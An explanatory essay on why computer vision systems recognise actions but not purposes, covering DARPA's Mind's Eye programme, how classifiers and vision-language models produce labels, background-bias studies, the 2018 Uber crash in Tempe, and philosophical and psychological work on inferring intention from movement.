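# Why computer vision recognises actions but not their purposes, and how this lets it be deceived

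## From seeing a movement to knowing its purpose

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images and video. From footage of a soldier walking down a road, a vision system can report that there is a person in the picture and that he is walking. The same footage fits at least five accounts of why he is walking:

- He is on patrol.
- He is fleeing a fight.
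- He is on his way to surrender.
- He is fetching water.
- He is luring a pursuer into an ambush.

An opposing commander would want to respond differently to each. The report "walking" is true in all five cases, so it does not help the commander choose a response. An *action label* is a vision system's name for what someone is visibly doing, such as "walking". A *purpose*, or intention, is the goal for which the person acts, which is not itself visible. People exploit the difference between the two with disguises, decoys and staged behaviour. The difference matters most where software helps to decide whom a weapon may attack.

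### Four questions about one soldier

Someone who sets up a vision system to watch that road may want the answers to up to four questions.

1. Is a person there? The pixels of a single frame usually hold the answer: an outline, a texture, a contrast with the road.
2. What is he doing? Here the software generally needs several frames, since a man in mid-stride can look much like a man standing with his feet apart. It also needs a vocabulary of actions to choose from.
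3. Why is he doing it? This calls for *context*, meaning everything beyond the movement that bears on its purpose: the place, earlier events, other people, and general knowledge. Whether there is a well at the end of the road may matter more than the length of his stride.
4. What may the observer do about it? The answer depends on rules as well as facts. An army has its orders, and the law of war forbids attacks on some soldiers, including those who are surrendering.

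A system can therefore get the person and the walking right and still be no use to someone deciding whether to shoot.

*Human Action Recognition and Prediction* (2018), a survey, cites the philosopher Paul Ricoeur, who suggested approaching any action by asking who, what, why, how, where and when. The survey also says that people infer the goal of a movement by working out what end state it would bring about, given the constraints of the situation. For example, a soldier carrying an empty can on a road that leads to a well will end up with water. Without the can and the well, an observer would have very little evidence from which to infer that goal.

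An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, gives a harder case. A man waits in the square of a war-torn city. A woman hands him something and walks quickly away. Fifteen minutes later someone else gives him another package and sprints off. He puts the two pieces together, sets the result down in the middle of the square and leaves. The object could be a bomb, or the man could be a city worker putting up a sign. A program could label every step correctly ("wait", "take", "put down", "leave") and produce the same list for both. The article argues that a human observer would know to examine the object or detain the man. The observer does not see the man's purpose either, but knows that more evidence is needed and goes to get it.

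### The software in plain terms

Most current vision software learns from examples rather than written rules. These examples, called *training data*, are images or videos, often paired with the answers that the software should learn to give. People commonly supply those answers. *Video In Sentences Out* (2012) describes how the US military research agency DARPA did this for one collection of short films. DARPA used workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to mark each of 48 verbs as present or absent in each film.

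An *object detector* finds certain kinds of things in a picture, such as people or trucks, and marks where each one is. A *classifier* assigns its input to categories from a fixed list. If the list contains "walk" and "run" but not "lure", no footage will make the classifier output "lure".

A *vision-language model* takes images or video together with text and responds in words, so a user can ask it why the soldier is walking. It will normally give an answer, but that answer may not be based on anything in the footage.

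Unlike older classifiers, these models carry general knowledge about wells, patrols and white flags, because their training data covers so much text and imagery. *Looking Beyond the Obvious* (Mago, Mettes and Rudinac, 2025) argues that large models of this sort supply the context and broad knowledge needed to understand abstract ideas in video. It also warns that without reasoning about intent and culture, a system may recognise "crowd gathering" but not whether the crowd is protesting, celebrating or caught in an emergency. This argument concerns what such systems need and does not establish how often they fail.

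### What a deceiver can aim at

To deceive someone is to make them believe something false. Software probably doesn't have beliefs, but people and weapons act on its outputs. With a vision system, we therefore need to check both whether the output is false and whether it leads whoever relies on it to a false conclusion, which even a true output can do. A deceiver can try to affect whether the observer notices something, what the observer thinks it is, or why the observer thinks it is acting.

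The soldier on the road could try to deceive the enemy in several ways. He could hide under something so that an object detector finds no person, as US Marines once did in a test. He could dress as a farmer, or prop up a uniformed dummy to draw enemy fire. He could also walk in plain view, pretending not to know he is being followed, while his comrades wait in ambush round the bend.

The stroll deceives the pursuer without any error in the software. The detector correctly finds a person, and the classifier correctly labels his action "walking". A more accurate classifier would output the same label, and the pursuer who read it would still walk into the ambush. A system that outputs only action labels cannot be wrong about purpose, because it outputs nothing about purpose. The mistake occurs when a person or another program infers the wrong purpose from the label.

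### Mind's Eye

In March 2010, DARPA announced Mind's Eye, a programme that tried to move machines from recognising objects to recognising actions and, to some extent, the reasons for them. The notice to industry, in AIA's *Mind's Eye Industry Day April 20, 2010* (2010), compared objects to nouns and actions to verbs. Machine vision had made continual progress in recognising objects, and Mind's Eye was meant to add actions and the ability to reason about them. DARPA wanted a "smart camera" that could report on activity in an area, mounted on a ground robot small enough for a soldier to carry.

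DARPA's call for proposals used "reasoning" to mean inferring what happened off camera and predicting what would happen next, according to *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024). Live Science's *'Smart Camera' to Boost Robotic Visual Intelligence* interpreted the goal more broadly, to include the motives and reasons behind a movement. Under DARPA's definition, if a man carries an object into a building and comes out without it, the system should infer that he left it inside. In DARPA's example of prediction, a boy walks up to a soldier with an object in his hands, and the system should expect, based on earlier cases, that he will hand it over. Widder and colleagues remark that in some present-day operations a soldier might respond to the same approach with lethal force.

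Prediction of this kind can substitute for knowing a person's purpose in ordinary situations. If most boys who bring a box to a soldier hand it over, the system will usually predict correctly without any information about why the boy came. But a boy with a bomb in the box could approach in exactly the same way.

Twelve research teams and three engineering companies took part. The machines had to recognise 48 verbs, describe a scene in a sentence or so, fill in what the video left out, and flag unusual events. Lawlor's *Seeing Eye Systems Learn to Discern* gives an example of a scene that was supposed to trigger an alert: men get out of a truck, dig a hole, put something in it and drive away. A crew laying a cable might also trigger it. James Donlon, the programme's manager, told Lawlor that the programme was not intended to take the human out of the loop.

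DARPA gave the first official results in a budget document, *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2012). It stated that its prototypes had described every one of more than 8,000 videos "with recognition performance comparable to humans", but gave no figures. About halfway through the programme, however, Donlon told an industry meeting that the difference between a machine's description of a scene and a person's was "quite vast still", VentureBeat reported. He also showed some of the systems' mistakes, according to the trade report *DARPA seeks breakthroughs in computer vision*. One system had described a collision between two shopping carts as "the car left". Classifiers did especially badly at recognising giving and taking, where the distinguishing movement is in the forearm.

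*Recognition and localization of relevant human behavior in videos* (Bouma, Burghouts and colleagues, 2013) reports the Dutch team's results on the programme's first-year clips. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing, their system averaged 0.37 across the verbs, up from 0.11 a year earlier. The system also discarded irrelevant labels before anyone saw them, and the paper's first example of such a label is "walk".

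Barbu, Barrett and colleagues (2014), in *Seeing is Worse than Believing*, made the task easier by using only second-year footage of the six actions on which human judges agreed best, including walking. Seven recognition programs got between 31% and 52% right, where guessing would give 17%. The researchers then showed the same clips to people in a brain scanner and trained a classifier on the scans. It was right about 70% of the time when trained on scans from the same person, but only 35% of the time when trained on scans from other people. The 70% result shows that the clips held information the recognition programs failed to extract, so at least some of the failure was in the software.

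*Collecting and Annotating the Large Continuous Action Dataset* (Barrett, Xu and colleagues, 2015) widened the test to 24 verbs, and the best of eight programs got 16.7% right, against 5.6% for chance. People had trouble too. Five annotators marked when each action began and ended. On a scale where 1 is full agreement, pairs of them scored only about 0.3 to 0.6 when a match required their time spans to overlap by half. Because people agreed so little, "comparable to humans" is a less demanding standard than it sounds.

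All these tests scored programs on action labels, not purposes, and the labels could not have taught a program to recognise purposes. The film crews staged some of the scenes under directions such as "SALESMAN_INSIST", "AVOIDBADGUY" and "UPTONOGOOD", so someone on the set knew what the characters were trying to do. But that information was kept only in the file names. The annotators recorded 24 verbs and counted people, vehicles, weapons and a couple of other objects, so a program trained on their annotations could not learn that a man was up to no good.

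Some of the verbs still implied a purpose. Colorado State University's *Mind's Eye*, a web page by one of the teams, shows a clip of a man in a black jacket who, according to the software, "arrives". The team calls this debatable, because he may have reached his destination or may simply have stopped to meet a man in red. "Arrive" and "stop" can describe the same movement, and the right choice depends on where the man meant to go. "Flee" and "run", which were both on the list, raise the same difficulty.

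*Communications of the ACM* had described a five-year programme, but its funding ended sooner. DARPA's budget documents show $10 million for fiscal year 2011, $13.4 million for 2012, $4.8 million for 2013 and nothing afterwards. The agency demonstrated three prototype smart cameras to the Army, according to DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2013). DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2014) adds two prototypes from the final year and algorithms released to other researchers, but no camera in service. A sister programme, Visual Media Reasoning, was meant to answer four of Ricoeur's six questions, leaving out how and why. It was to tell analysts who and what appeared in enemy photographs and videos, and where and when the enemy had made them.

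Donlon had also wanted the machines to deal with "attempts of people to fool the camera". Ten years after the launch of Mind's Eye, Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Tech That Can Trick Computer Vision* (2020) reported that DARPA was asking for better techniques to disrupt machine vision systems without knowing how their makers had built or trained them.

### The model or the camera

It is unclear how much of the gap between recognising a movement and knowing its purpose comes from the models and how much from the limits of what a camera can show. The programs of 2014 struggled with "carry" and "dig", so their scores are a poor guide to the models of 2026. But the footage of the soldier contains no more information than it would have in 2014.

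One rough way to tell whether a failure comes from the model or the footage is to show the same footage to a careful human expert. If the expert can tell the patrol from the ambush and the software cannot, the information was there and a better model might extract it. If the expert cannot tell either, the footage may not contain the answer. The test is imperfect, since people also misread intentions and a program might pick up cues that people miss. Better training can help a model that overlooks the can in the soldier's hand, but if the footage shows no can and no well, somebody has to supply other evidence, such as an hour of earlier video, an intercepted message, or the soldier's response to a shout.

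## How software turns video into an action label

A camera pointed at the soldier on the road records still pictures, called frames, often 25 or 30 a second. A computer stores each frame as a grid of numbers for colour and brightness. To turn those numbers into the word "walking", the software has to discard nearly everything in the footage. The details it keeps depend on what its makers rewarded during training, and they have seldom rewarded evidence of purpose.

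### From frames to scores

Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025), in *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, describe a system whose parts are easy to tell apart. Given video of the soldier, it would go through these steps:

1. The software splits the video into frames.
2. An object detector draws boxes around the people and objects in a frame. It attaches a *confidence score* to each box, a number between 0 and 1, and the software keeps the highest-scoring box with the label "person". This step is detection.
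3. Another program traces the outline of the person in that box and follows it through the other frames, so that the software treats the man at the bend and the man at the gate as one man. This step is tracking.
4. A neural network, which is a long chain of adjustable calculations, takes eight evenly spaced frames, each reduced to 224 by 224 pixels. It converts them into a much shorter list of numbers called *features*. Nobody chooses the features by hand. Some may respond to the angle of a leg, others to a patch of green.
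5. The last layer of the network combines the features into one score for each label on its list.
6. The software turns these scores into confidence scores and outputs the label with the highest one.

Many action classifiers skip detection and tracking and process whole frames, so a wall or a row of trees can affect the features as easily as the soldier's legs.

*Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert, 2026) describes three of the ways designers get movement into the features. SlowFast runs two networks side by side, one on a few frames for fine visual detail and one on many frames for rapid motion, and merges the results. MViT analyses the video at several scales, which helps it recognise both large movements, such as cartwheels, and small ones, such as crying. TC-CLIP compresses the most informative patches of a whole clip into a few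 summaries.

All of these designs lose information. Eight evenly spaced frames from a ten-second clip are more than a second apart, so a quick hand signal from the soldier to his comrades could fall between two of them, and no later step could recover it.

### From scores to a label

The usual way to turn scores into confidence scores is a formula called *softmax*. If the network gives label i the score zᵢ, and there are n labels, then the confidence score for label i is

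pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

where e is about 2.718. Suppose the list has only three labels, and the footage of the soldier gets scores of 4, 2 and 1.

| Label | Score | e to the power of the score | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 4 | 54.6 | 84% |
| Running | 2 | 7.4 | 11% |
| Standing | 1 | 2.7 | 4% |

The middle column adds up to 64.7, and each confidence score is a label's share of that total. The shares add up to 100%, apart from rounding, whatever the footage shows. If the soldier is crawling, the software still divides 100% among walking, running and standing, and one of them gets the highest score.

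Low scores for every label can still produce high confidence, because the formula depends only on the gaps between scores. Scores of −6, −8 and −9 also give 84%, 11% and 4%. So "walking, 84%" means only that the network scored walking higher than running and standing by a certain margin. The software may not be right 84% of the time, and the action in the video may not be on its list.

Engineers can add a label such as "other", or make the software withhold an answer when the top score is low. Both help, but the software then needs a rule for handling things it has not identified. A bad rule of this kind contributed to the death in Tempe described below.

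### Why training does not reward finding a purpose

The network starts with more or less random settings and produces useless scores. Training improves the scores by reducing a penalty, commonly the negative logarithm of the confidence score the network gave to the correct label. In the example above, the penalty is 0.17 if the correct label is "walking" and 2.17 if it is "running". The training program adjusts the network's settings slightly to reduce the penalty, then repeats this over very many examples.

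Two training clips, one of a soldier on patrol and one of a soldier on his way to surrender, can both have the correct label "walking". The penalty depends only on the score for "walking", so distinguishing between the two cases does not reduce it. Some features may still differ between the clips, for instance because one soldier has no rifle, but nothing in training leads the network to connect that difference with surrender.

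Adding labels such as "patrolling" and "surrendering" would change what the network is trained to predict. But the annotators would have to know which soldiers were patrolling and which were surrendering. If they had only the same short clips as the network, they would often be guessing, and the network would learn to reproduce their guesses.

### Models that can answer "why"

CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, lets an engineer change the list of action labels without retraining it. It converts an image and a piece of text into lists of numbers and measures how well they match. To classify actions, the engineer writes the labels as text, and CLIP picks the one that best matches the image. The engineer can add "surrendering" to the list, but CLIP can still only pick from the labels it is given.

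Vision-language models go further and write their own answers. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025) describes how to build one from a video model and a language model. A small connecting network converts the video model's output into the kind of input the language model normally gets from words. The researchers trained the connector on image captions, then trained the full model, first on questions about images and then on video captions and questions about video. The full training set had 88.5 million image-text or video-text pairs.

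A language model of this type writes its answer one word fragment at a time, typically using softmax to choose each fragment from a vocabulary of many thousands. These fragments replace the closed list of actions, and the model can combine them into "he is fetching water" or any other explanation.

Such a model learns about purposes mostly from what people have written about them in captions, news reports and novels. Training rewards the model for matching this text, which nobody has checked against the real intentions of the people in the videos. The model can therefore learn which explanation usually goes with a scene and give it even when the footage supports a different one.

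Similar errors occur with plain actions, where they are easier to measure. *MoHallBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source video-language models on more than 11,000 clips, asking about actions that the clips did not contain. One test used clips of actions with predictable endings, such as a long jump, and cut them before the ending. The models tended to report the ending anyway. This was the most severe of the study's three kinds of error, and models that recognised actual actions well often failed when asked about actions that did not occur. A model with this habit might report that a man threw something when he had only drawn back his arm.

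In *CounterVid*, Poppi, Uzkent and colleagues (2026) attribute such errors to models relying on language patterns instead of the motion in the video. To correct this, they generate several artificial clips from one starting frame, so that the scene and the person stay the same and only the action changes. They then train a model to prefer the description that fits each clip. Because the scene alone can't identify the action, the model has to use the movement. They report substantial improvements in two families of models.

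Only some models have this weakness. *Seeing vs. Believing* (2026) tested people and models on 400 still scenes of counter-intuitive actions. People and the leading proprietary models did very well, while open-source models that answered without step-by-step reasoning did no better than chance. Letting those models reason first helped, but some then reasoned their way to answers that contradicted what the picture plainly showed. Explaining an odd action is a separate matter from naming it correctly, and a later section covers it.

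### Models that predict what comes next

Assran and colleagues first trained V-JEPA 2, the video model they later joined to a language model, without captions or labels. They gave it over a million hours of video with parts hidden and trained it to predict a numerical summary of the hidden parts. Predicting a summary instead of pixels lets the model ignore unpredictable details, such as the position of every blade of grass, and focus on things like the path of a moving object.

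To test whether the model could anticipate human actions, Assran and colleagues added a small classifier and trained it on 100 hours of cooking footage from cameras worn by the cooks. The classifier receives a clip that stops one second before the next action and predicts five candidates from a list of 3,568 actions. Averaged across the actions, the five predictions included the right one 39.7% of the time, up from 27.6% for the previous best model. In one case the top prediction, "wash sink", was correct, though "turn on water" would also have made sense.

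Accuracy dropped sharply when the model had to predict two, four or ten seconds ahead. The classifier did nearly as well without the part of the model that forecasts the future, and the researchers concluded that the kitchen test mostly requires understanding the present scene. Someone standing at a sink with a sponge is likely to wash something, and a model can guess this without representing what the cook is trying to achieve.

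The successors have improved on this only modestly. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) extended the training to the visible parts of the video as well as the hidden ones, and reached 40.8% on the kitchen test. *Human-JEPA* (Wei, Sun and Zhao, 2026) adapted that model to footage of people, and always hid the second half of each four-second clip. The model therefore had to continue the scene, whereas earlier methods let it fill gaps partly by copying from nearby frames. At every point up to two seconds ahead, the adapted model's forecasts were more accurate than assuming that nothing would change. However, the adaptation slightly reduced its accuracy in naming actions, from 70.8% to 68.2% on one set of 120 actions.

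Predictive models get their evidence about purposes from what people do next. In one respect this is better evidence than captions, because nobody has to guess at a motive and write it down. But a purpose affects training only if it changes the picture before the clip ends. A soldier on patrol and a soldier leading his pursuers into an ambush may look the same for the next two seconds, and perhaps for ten minutes. During that time, distinguishing them doesn't improve the model's predictions.

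Assran and colleagues also made a version that controls a robot arm, trained on less than 62 hours of robot video. People give it a goal as a picture, for example of a cup in its intended place, and the software searches for movements that would bring the scene closer to that picture. The robot experiments did not test the separate problem of working out what goal another person has in mind.

### Naming the action from the background

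During training, a network learns to use anything in a clip that helps it predict the label, even if that isn't the movement. If every skiing clip shows snow, the network can reduce its error by labelling any clip with snow "skiing". Researchers call this tendency to identify an action from the scene instead of the person's movement *background bias*.

To measure how much a model relies on the background, Zhou and colleagues used clips that placed a person cut from one video into the scene of another, such as a person eating ice cream on a basketball court. They recorded how often the model's label matched the person's action and how often it matched the action associated with the background. The two rates need not add up to 100%, since a label can match neither.

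With 400 actions to choose from, CLIP named the person's action in 4.3% of clips and the background's action in 15.1%. This is partly because CLIP takes single images. It received only the middle frame of each clip, which showed the person's pose but not their motion. However, Slow-Only, a classifier that uses several frames, also named the background's action more often (26.2% of clips) than the person's (11.7%).

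The results depended heavily on the scene. When the background came from a weather forecast, CLIP labelled the video "presenting weather forecast" 89.1% of the time and gave the person's real action only 3.6% of the time. Ice rinks and toilets also had a strong effect. But backgrounds from clarinet videos never produced the label "playing clarinet", presumably because people play the clarinet in many places. The background is most useful to a model when the scene is distinctive and nearly always goes with the same action.

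Zhou and colleagues then gave the models an easier task, with five choices: the person's action, the background's action and three random ones. These rates are much higher than those for 400 labels, but the two sets are not comparable. Guessing would give 20% in each column.

| Model | Named the person's action | Named the background's action |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only | 35.8% | 55.4% |
| CLIP | 29.3% | 53.7% |
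| SigLIP2, a newer model similar to CLIP | 25.5% | 58.9% |
| InternVL3, 8 billion parameters | 40.3% | 48.8% |
| InternVL3, 78 billion parameters | 45.7% | 48.4% |

InternVL3, a vision-language model, relied on the background less than the other models did, but it still chose the action the background suggested more often than the right one. A version with almost ten times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, scored about five points higher but made about as many background errors. Almost all of the improvement came from choosing the three random options about half as often. The larger model was therefore better at rejecting implausible answers, but not the action the background suggested, which was plausible.

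Giving the model more frames increased correct answers and reduced background errors. This makes sense because extra frames add little new information about the pasted scene but a good deal about how the person is moving.

Pasted clips are artificial, and the effect might be smaller in ordinary footage. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they tested only a few models. However, models did poorly on real videos of people miming actions without the usual setting. Slow-Only was right 6.3% of the time and CLIP 5.8%.

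Băltărețu and colleagues made 8,400 computer-generated clips of 20 actions, with two camera distances and three outdoor backgrounds, so they could repeat exactly the same movement while changing one thing at a time. An autumn park background made models favour a few answers, such as "golf", whatever the figure was doing. Changing the background had fairly little effect on how models recognised jogging and cartwheels.

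Camera distance mattered too, but its effect depended on the action. With the camera about one metre away, the models did worse on jogging and cartwheels, because arms and legs went out of frame. They did better on drinking and crying, which involve small movements of the hands and face.

The study's main subject was skin colour. Changing only the figure's skin tone sometimes changed the label, in one case from "cartwheeling" to "capoeira", a Brazilian martial art. After a statistical correction for multiple comparisons, hardly any pair of skin tones stood out from the rest, so the evidence for a consistent bias against one group is weak. But the labels depended on something other than the movement, and those from TC-CLIP, the most accurate model, changed most easily. Two of the five models performed close to chance on the simulated clips even in favourable conditions, which suggests that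 using simulated people itself makes recognition harder. This is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on, which is discussed again in the section on disguises.

### Taking the background away

The obvious remedy is to delete the background. Zhou and colleagues used the detection and tracking steps described earlier to black out everything except the person in the videos given to Slow-Only. They trained and tested the model on a smaller set of 50 actions, and compared blacking out the background with several milder remedies.

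| Version of Slow-Only | Ordinary clips: correct | Swapped clips: correct | Swapped clips: named the background's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole frames | 49.9% | 9.6% | 23.4% |
| Person only | 23.5% | 23.3% | 2.1% |
| Whole frames, with adjustable weight on the person | 52.0% | 12.8% | 19.6% |
| Whole frames, with extra training on new backgrounds | 46.6% | 14.7% | 14.4% |
| Two branches, with extra training on new backgrounds | 39.7% | 24.3% | 7.7% |

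Deleting the background nearly eliminated the bias, but the classifier then scored only about 23% on both ordinary and swapped clips, down from 49.9% on ordinary ones. More than half of its original accuracy therefore seems to have depended on the surroundings. Some of that dependence was probably legitimate, because blacking out everything except the person also removes the violin from the violinist and the water from the swimmer, and it would remove the can from the soldier's hand.

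The milder remedies keep the surroundings but reduce their influence. In the version with an adjustable weight, the network multiplies its features for the person by 1 + α and its features for the background by 1 − α, and it learns a value of α between −1 and 1. At α = 0.5, the person's features get three times the weight of the background's. The two-branch version processes the whole frame and the cut-out person separately, then combines them. Without extra training, both versions slightly improved ordinary accuracy and reduced background errors by three or four points.

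Extra training on people pasted into random scenes reduced the bias more, because the scene in those clips no longer predicted the action. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary clips, where the scene does help predict the action. No version scored best on both ordinary and swapped clips.

Owners of a large vision-language model usually can't rebuild it, so Zhou and colleagues also tried changing the question. When asked a neutral question, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini named the action associated with the background in 51.4% of swapped clips. Telling it to focus on the person and ignore the surroundings reduced this to 47.0%. Another model then proposed 20 more wordings, the best of which reduced it to 41.6%. But wordings that mean the same thing to a person gave quite different results. One of the 20, an instruction to use only the person's physical actions and no background information, gave a rate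 of 50.3%. Instructions are easy to change, but the exact wording needs to be tested before it can be relied on.

A model that relies on the background to name a movement will fail when the scene is unusual. But as the soldier and the well showed, the surroundings are often the best available evidence of why someone is moving. If engineers remove the background to make the label "walking" more reliable, they remove the well too. It might be better to name the movement from the person alone, then use the scene when considering the purpose. Ordinary action training doesn't encourage this separation, because it rewards a model for producing the correct label, however the model arrives at it.

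### When the label supplies the purpose

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's automated driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), explains second by second what the software was doing.

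Unlike in the cases above, the labels here named objects instead of actions, and most came from lidar, which measures distances with laser light, instead of from cameras. But Uber's software went further than an action classifier by giving most labelled objects a goal and using it to predict where they would go. For instance, it normally gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane, and it could give a bicycle the same goal. It gave objects labelled "other" no goal and treated them as standing still.

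The software also used the object's earlier positions in its prediction, but it ignored them whenever the label changed, and the woman's label changed repeatedly.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternately | Along the left lane and standing still, alternately |
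| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Throughout this time she was walking across the road. The software detected her early enough, but each time it changed her label it started again, treating her as an object that was either stationary or moving with the traffic. It planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible. By design, the software then delayed braking for one second, because Uber was worried that the car would react violently to false alarms and relied on the human operator to step in. The car was doing 39 miles per hour just before it hit her.

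A woman was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, where there was no crosswalk, and the software never labelled her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk. It could still have predicted from her speed and direction that she would cross, but only if it had kept detecting her and labelling her as a pedestrian.

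Her successive positions showed that she was moving towards the car's lane, and avoiding her did not require knowing why she was crossing. The software discarded those positions because its label for her had changed, and relied instead on a goal derived from the new label. Assuming that she would keep moving as she had been would have worked better here than assuming a purpose.

The labels were only part of what went wrong. The investigators found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. An attentive operator, they found, would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They also listed three contributing factors: Uber's poor safety culture, the state's weak oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Uber's system had also switched off the car's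 factory-fitted emergency braking. Volvo, the car's maker, later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, and its braking avoided the collision in 17 of them, though the simulation assumed perfectly working sensors.

Afterwards, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. Fox News' *Dashcam catches the moment self-driving Uber hits pedestrian* quotes the investigators as saying that Uber also updated it "to include jaywalking as a variable". Adding jaywalking covers one kind of behaviour the designers had left out. Keeping the earlier positions is a more general fix because it also helps when people cross for reasons, or in ways, that the designers didn't anticipate.

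## Why one movement fits many purposes

Uber's software needed only to predict the woman's path, but a commander watching the soldier on the road also needs to know his purpose. Philosophers have argued that movement alone is not enough to determine a person's purpose. A better camera might still help, since a man on his way to surrender may not walk quite like a man leading his pursuers into an ambush. Psychologists have measured how much movement reveals about purpose.

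### The man at the pump

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, a short book on what makes an action intentional, imagines a man pumping water into the cistern of a house. University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe’s Intention* reprints part of the passage. Someone has poisoned the water at its source. The people in the house are the leaders of a state that is exterminating Jews, and the poisoner hopes that better people will take power once they are dead. He has told the man at the pump all of this. The man's arm goes up and down, and at least four descriptions of what he is doing are true at once:

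- He is moving his arm up and down.
- He is pumping water.
- He is refilling the house's water supply.
- He is poisoning the people who live there.

The man pumping is also casting a face-like shadow on a rockery and making the pump click in a noticeable rhythm. To find out which of these things he is doing intentionally, Anscombe would ask him "Why are you doing that?" about each. If he gives a reason for pumping, he is pumping intentionally. If he says he didn't know he was beating out a rhythm, he was doing it, but not intentionally.

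In the list above, each description gives the purpose of the one before. He moves his arm to pump, pumps to refill the supply, and refills the supply to poison the household. An action label such as "pumping" comes early in this list. To reach the last description, an observer would have to know that the pump feeds the house, that the water is poisoned, and that the man knows it is. A camera that followed the pipe might show the first, and a chemist could establish the second. But no picture of the pump, however sharp, would show whether someone had told the man about the poison that morning.

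Suppose a second man takes over the pump and nobody tells him about the poison. His arm moves the same way and the same people die, but he intends only to refill the cistern. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with Oedipus, who struck a man intentionally and struck his father unintentionally with a single blow.

Asking the man may not settle the question either. Anscombe considers a man who knows about the poison but says he didn't care and was only doing his job. She asks whether people can determine their intentions just by saying what they are. People can also lie about their intentions or be mistaken about them. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, notes that someone who deceives himself may have false beliefs about why he acts.

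The pump example shows that movement alone does not determine purpose, but it should not be read as an argument that intentions are hidden. According to Speaks, Anscombe opposed the idea that an intention is purely inside the mind, and thought we should first consider what a person physically does. She also observed that people can usually tell straight away what someone is doing, and that most of what they report is intentional. If they see a woman reading, she normally means to be reading. But an observer who recognises reading or pumping is using more than movement, because he also sees the book or the pump and knows what it is for.

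### The surgeon and the sadist

The man at the pump performs one action that has several true descriptions. In *The motor theory of social cognition* (2005), the philosopher Pierre Jacob and the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod imagined a case in which one movement serves two opposed purposes. Dr Jekyll is a surgeon who removes the appendixes of anaesthetised patients. As Mr Hyde, he makes exactly the same hand movements on victims who are paralysed but awake, because he enjoys their pain. Jacob describes the case again in *What Do Mirror Neurons Contribute to Human Social Cognition?* (2008).

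Jacob argued against a theory about *mirror neurons*, brain cells that fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another perform it. Some researchers had proposed that the brain uses these cells to rehearse an observed movement and so work out the intention behind it. Jacob replied that a person has several intentions at once, and that a movement reveals at most the lowest-level one. Someone who presses a light switch has a *motor intention*, to push the switch down with a finger, and a *prior intention*, to turn the light on. The same push would turn the light off if it were already on. A woman at a party who points at her watch may be telling her partner that she wants to leave, or that the watch is wrong.

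The same argument applies to software that learns only from movement. It might learn to tell a careful cut from a clumsy one, but Jekyll and Hyde both cut carefully. Showing it more of the room would help only partly, because a paralysed victim can look much like an anaesthetised patient. A record of the drugs given would be better evidence than a picture of the body.

Jacob and Jeannerod stipulated that the movements were identical. Their example shows that identical movements could serve different purposes, but we need measurements to know whether real people with different purposes move identically. In *The case of Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde*, thirteen people reached for an object and either passed it to another person or set it down on a concave base. Their movements differed measurably between the two tasks, but the social purpose may not account for the whole difference, because a hand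 is a different target from a base.

### What a grasp gives away

In a more thorough test, *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics* (Cavallo, Koul and colleagues, 2016), 17 people reached for a glass bottle, either to drink from it or to pour water into a small glass. Cameras tracked reflective markers on each person's hand, and the researchers calculated 16 features of the movement, such as the height of the wrist, at ten points during the reach. Using these measurements, all taken before the person lifted the bottle, a statistical classifier assigned 92.3% of the movements to the right purpose, compared with about 50% for guessing.

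The researchers then tested whether people could do the same from video. They had 512 recorded grasps and cut each clip at the moment the fingers touched the bottle. The results depended on which clips the viewers saw:

- With the 100 most typical grasps from half of the recordings, 18 viewers did slightly better than chance. They scored 0.61 on a measure that combines answers with confidence, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.
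- With all 256 grasps from that half, 17 new viewers did no better than chance. They chose the right purpose 51.9% of the time.
- With 100 grasps from the other half, chosen because a model of the first viewers' answers predicted that people would find them easy, another 17 viewers were right 67.7% of the time.

Viewers relied partly on wrist height. They tended to answer "pour" when the wrist was less than about 14 centimetres above the table late in the reach, and "drink" when it was higher. *Action Observation Areas Represent Intentions From Subtle Kinematic Features* reports higher scores, 74% for drinking and 73% for pouring. These scores again matched what a model had predicted from the movements.

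So the assumption that a movement carries no information about its purpose is false, at least for grasping a bottle. The result also makes human experts a less reliable test of whether footage contains an answer, because on the full set of grasps people were close to guessing, while a classifier with precise measurements was nearly always right. The classifier's advantage may have come partly from the markers, which recorded positions in three dimensions, while viewers had to judge them from a flat picture.

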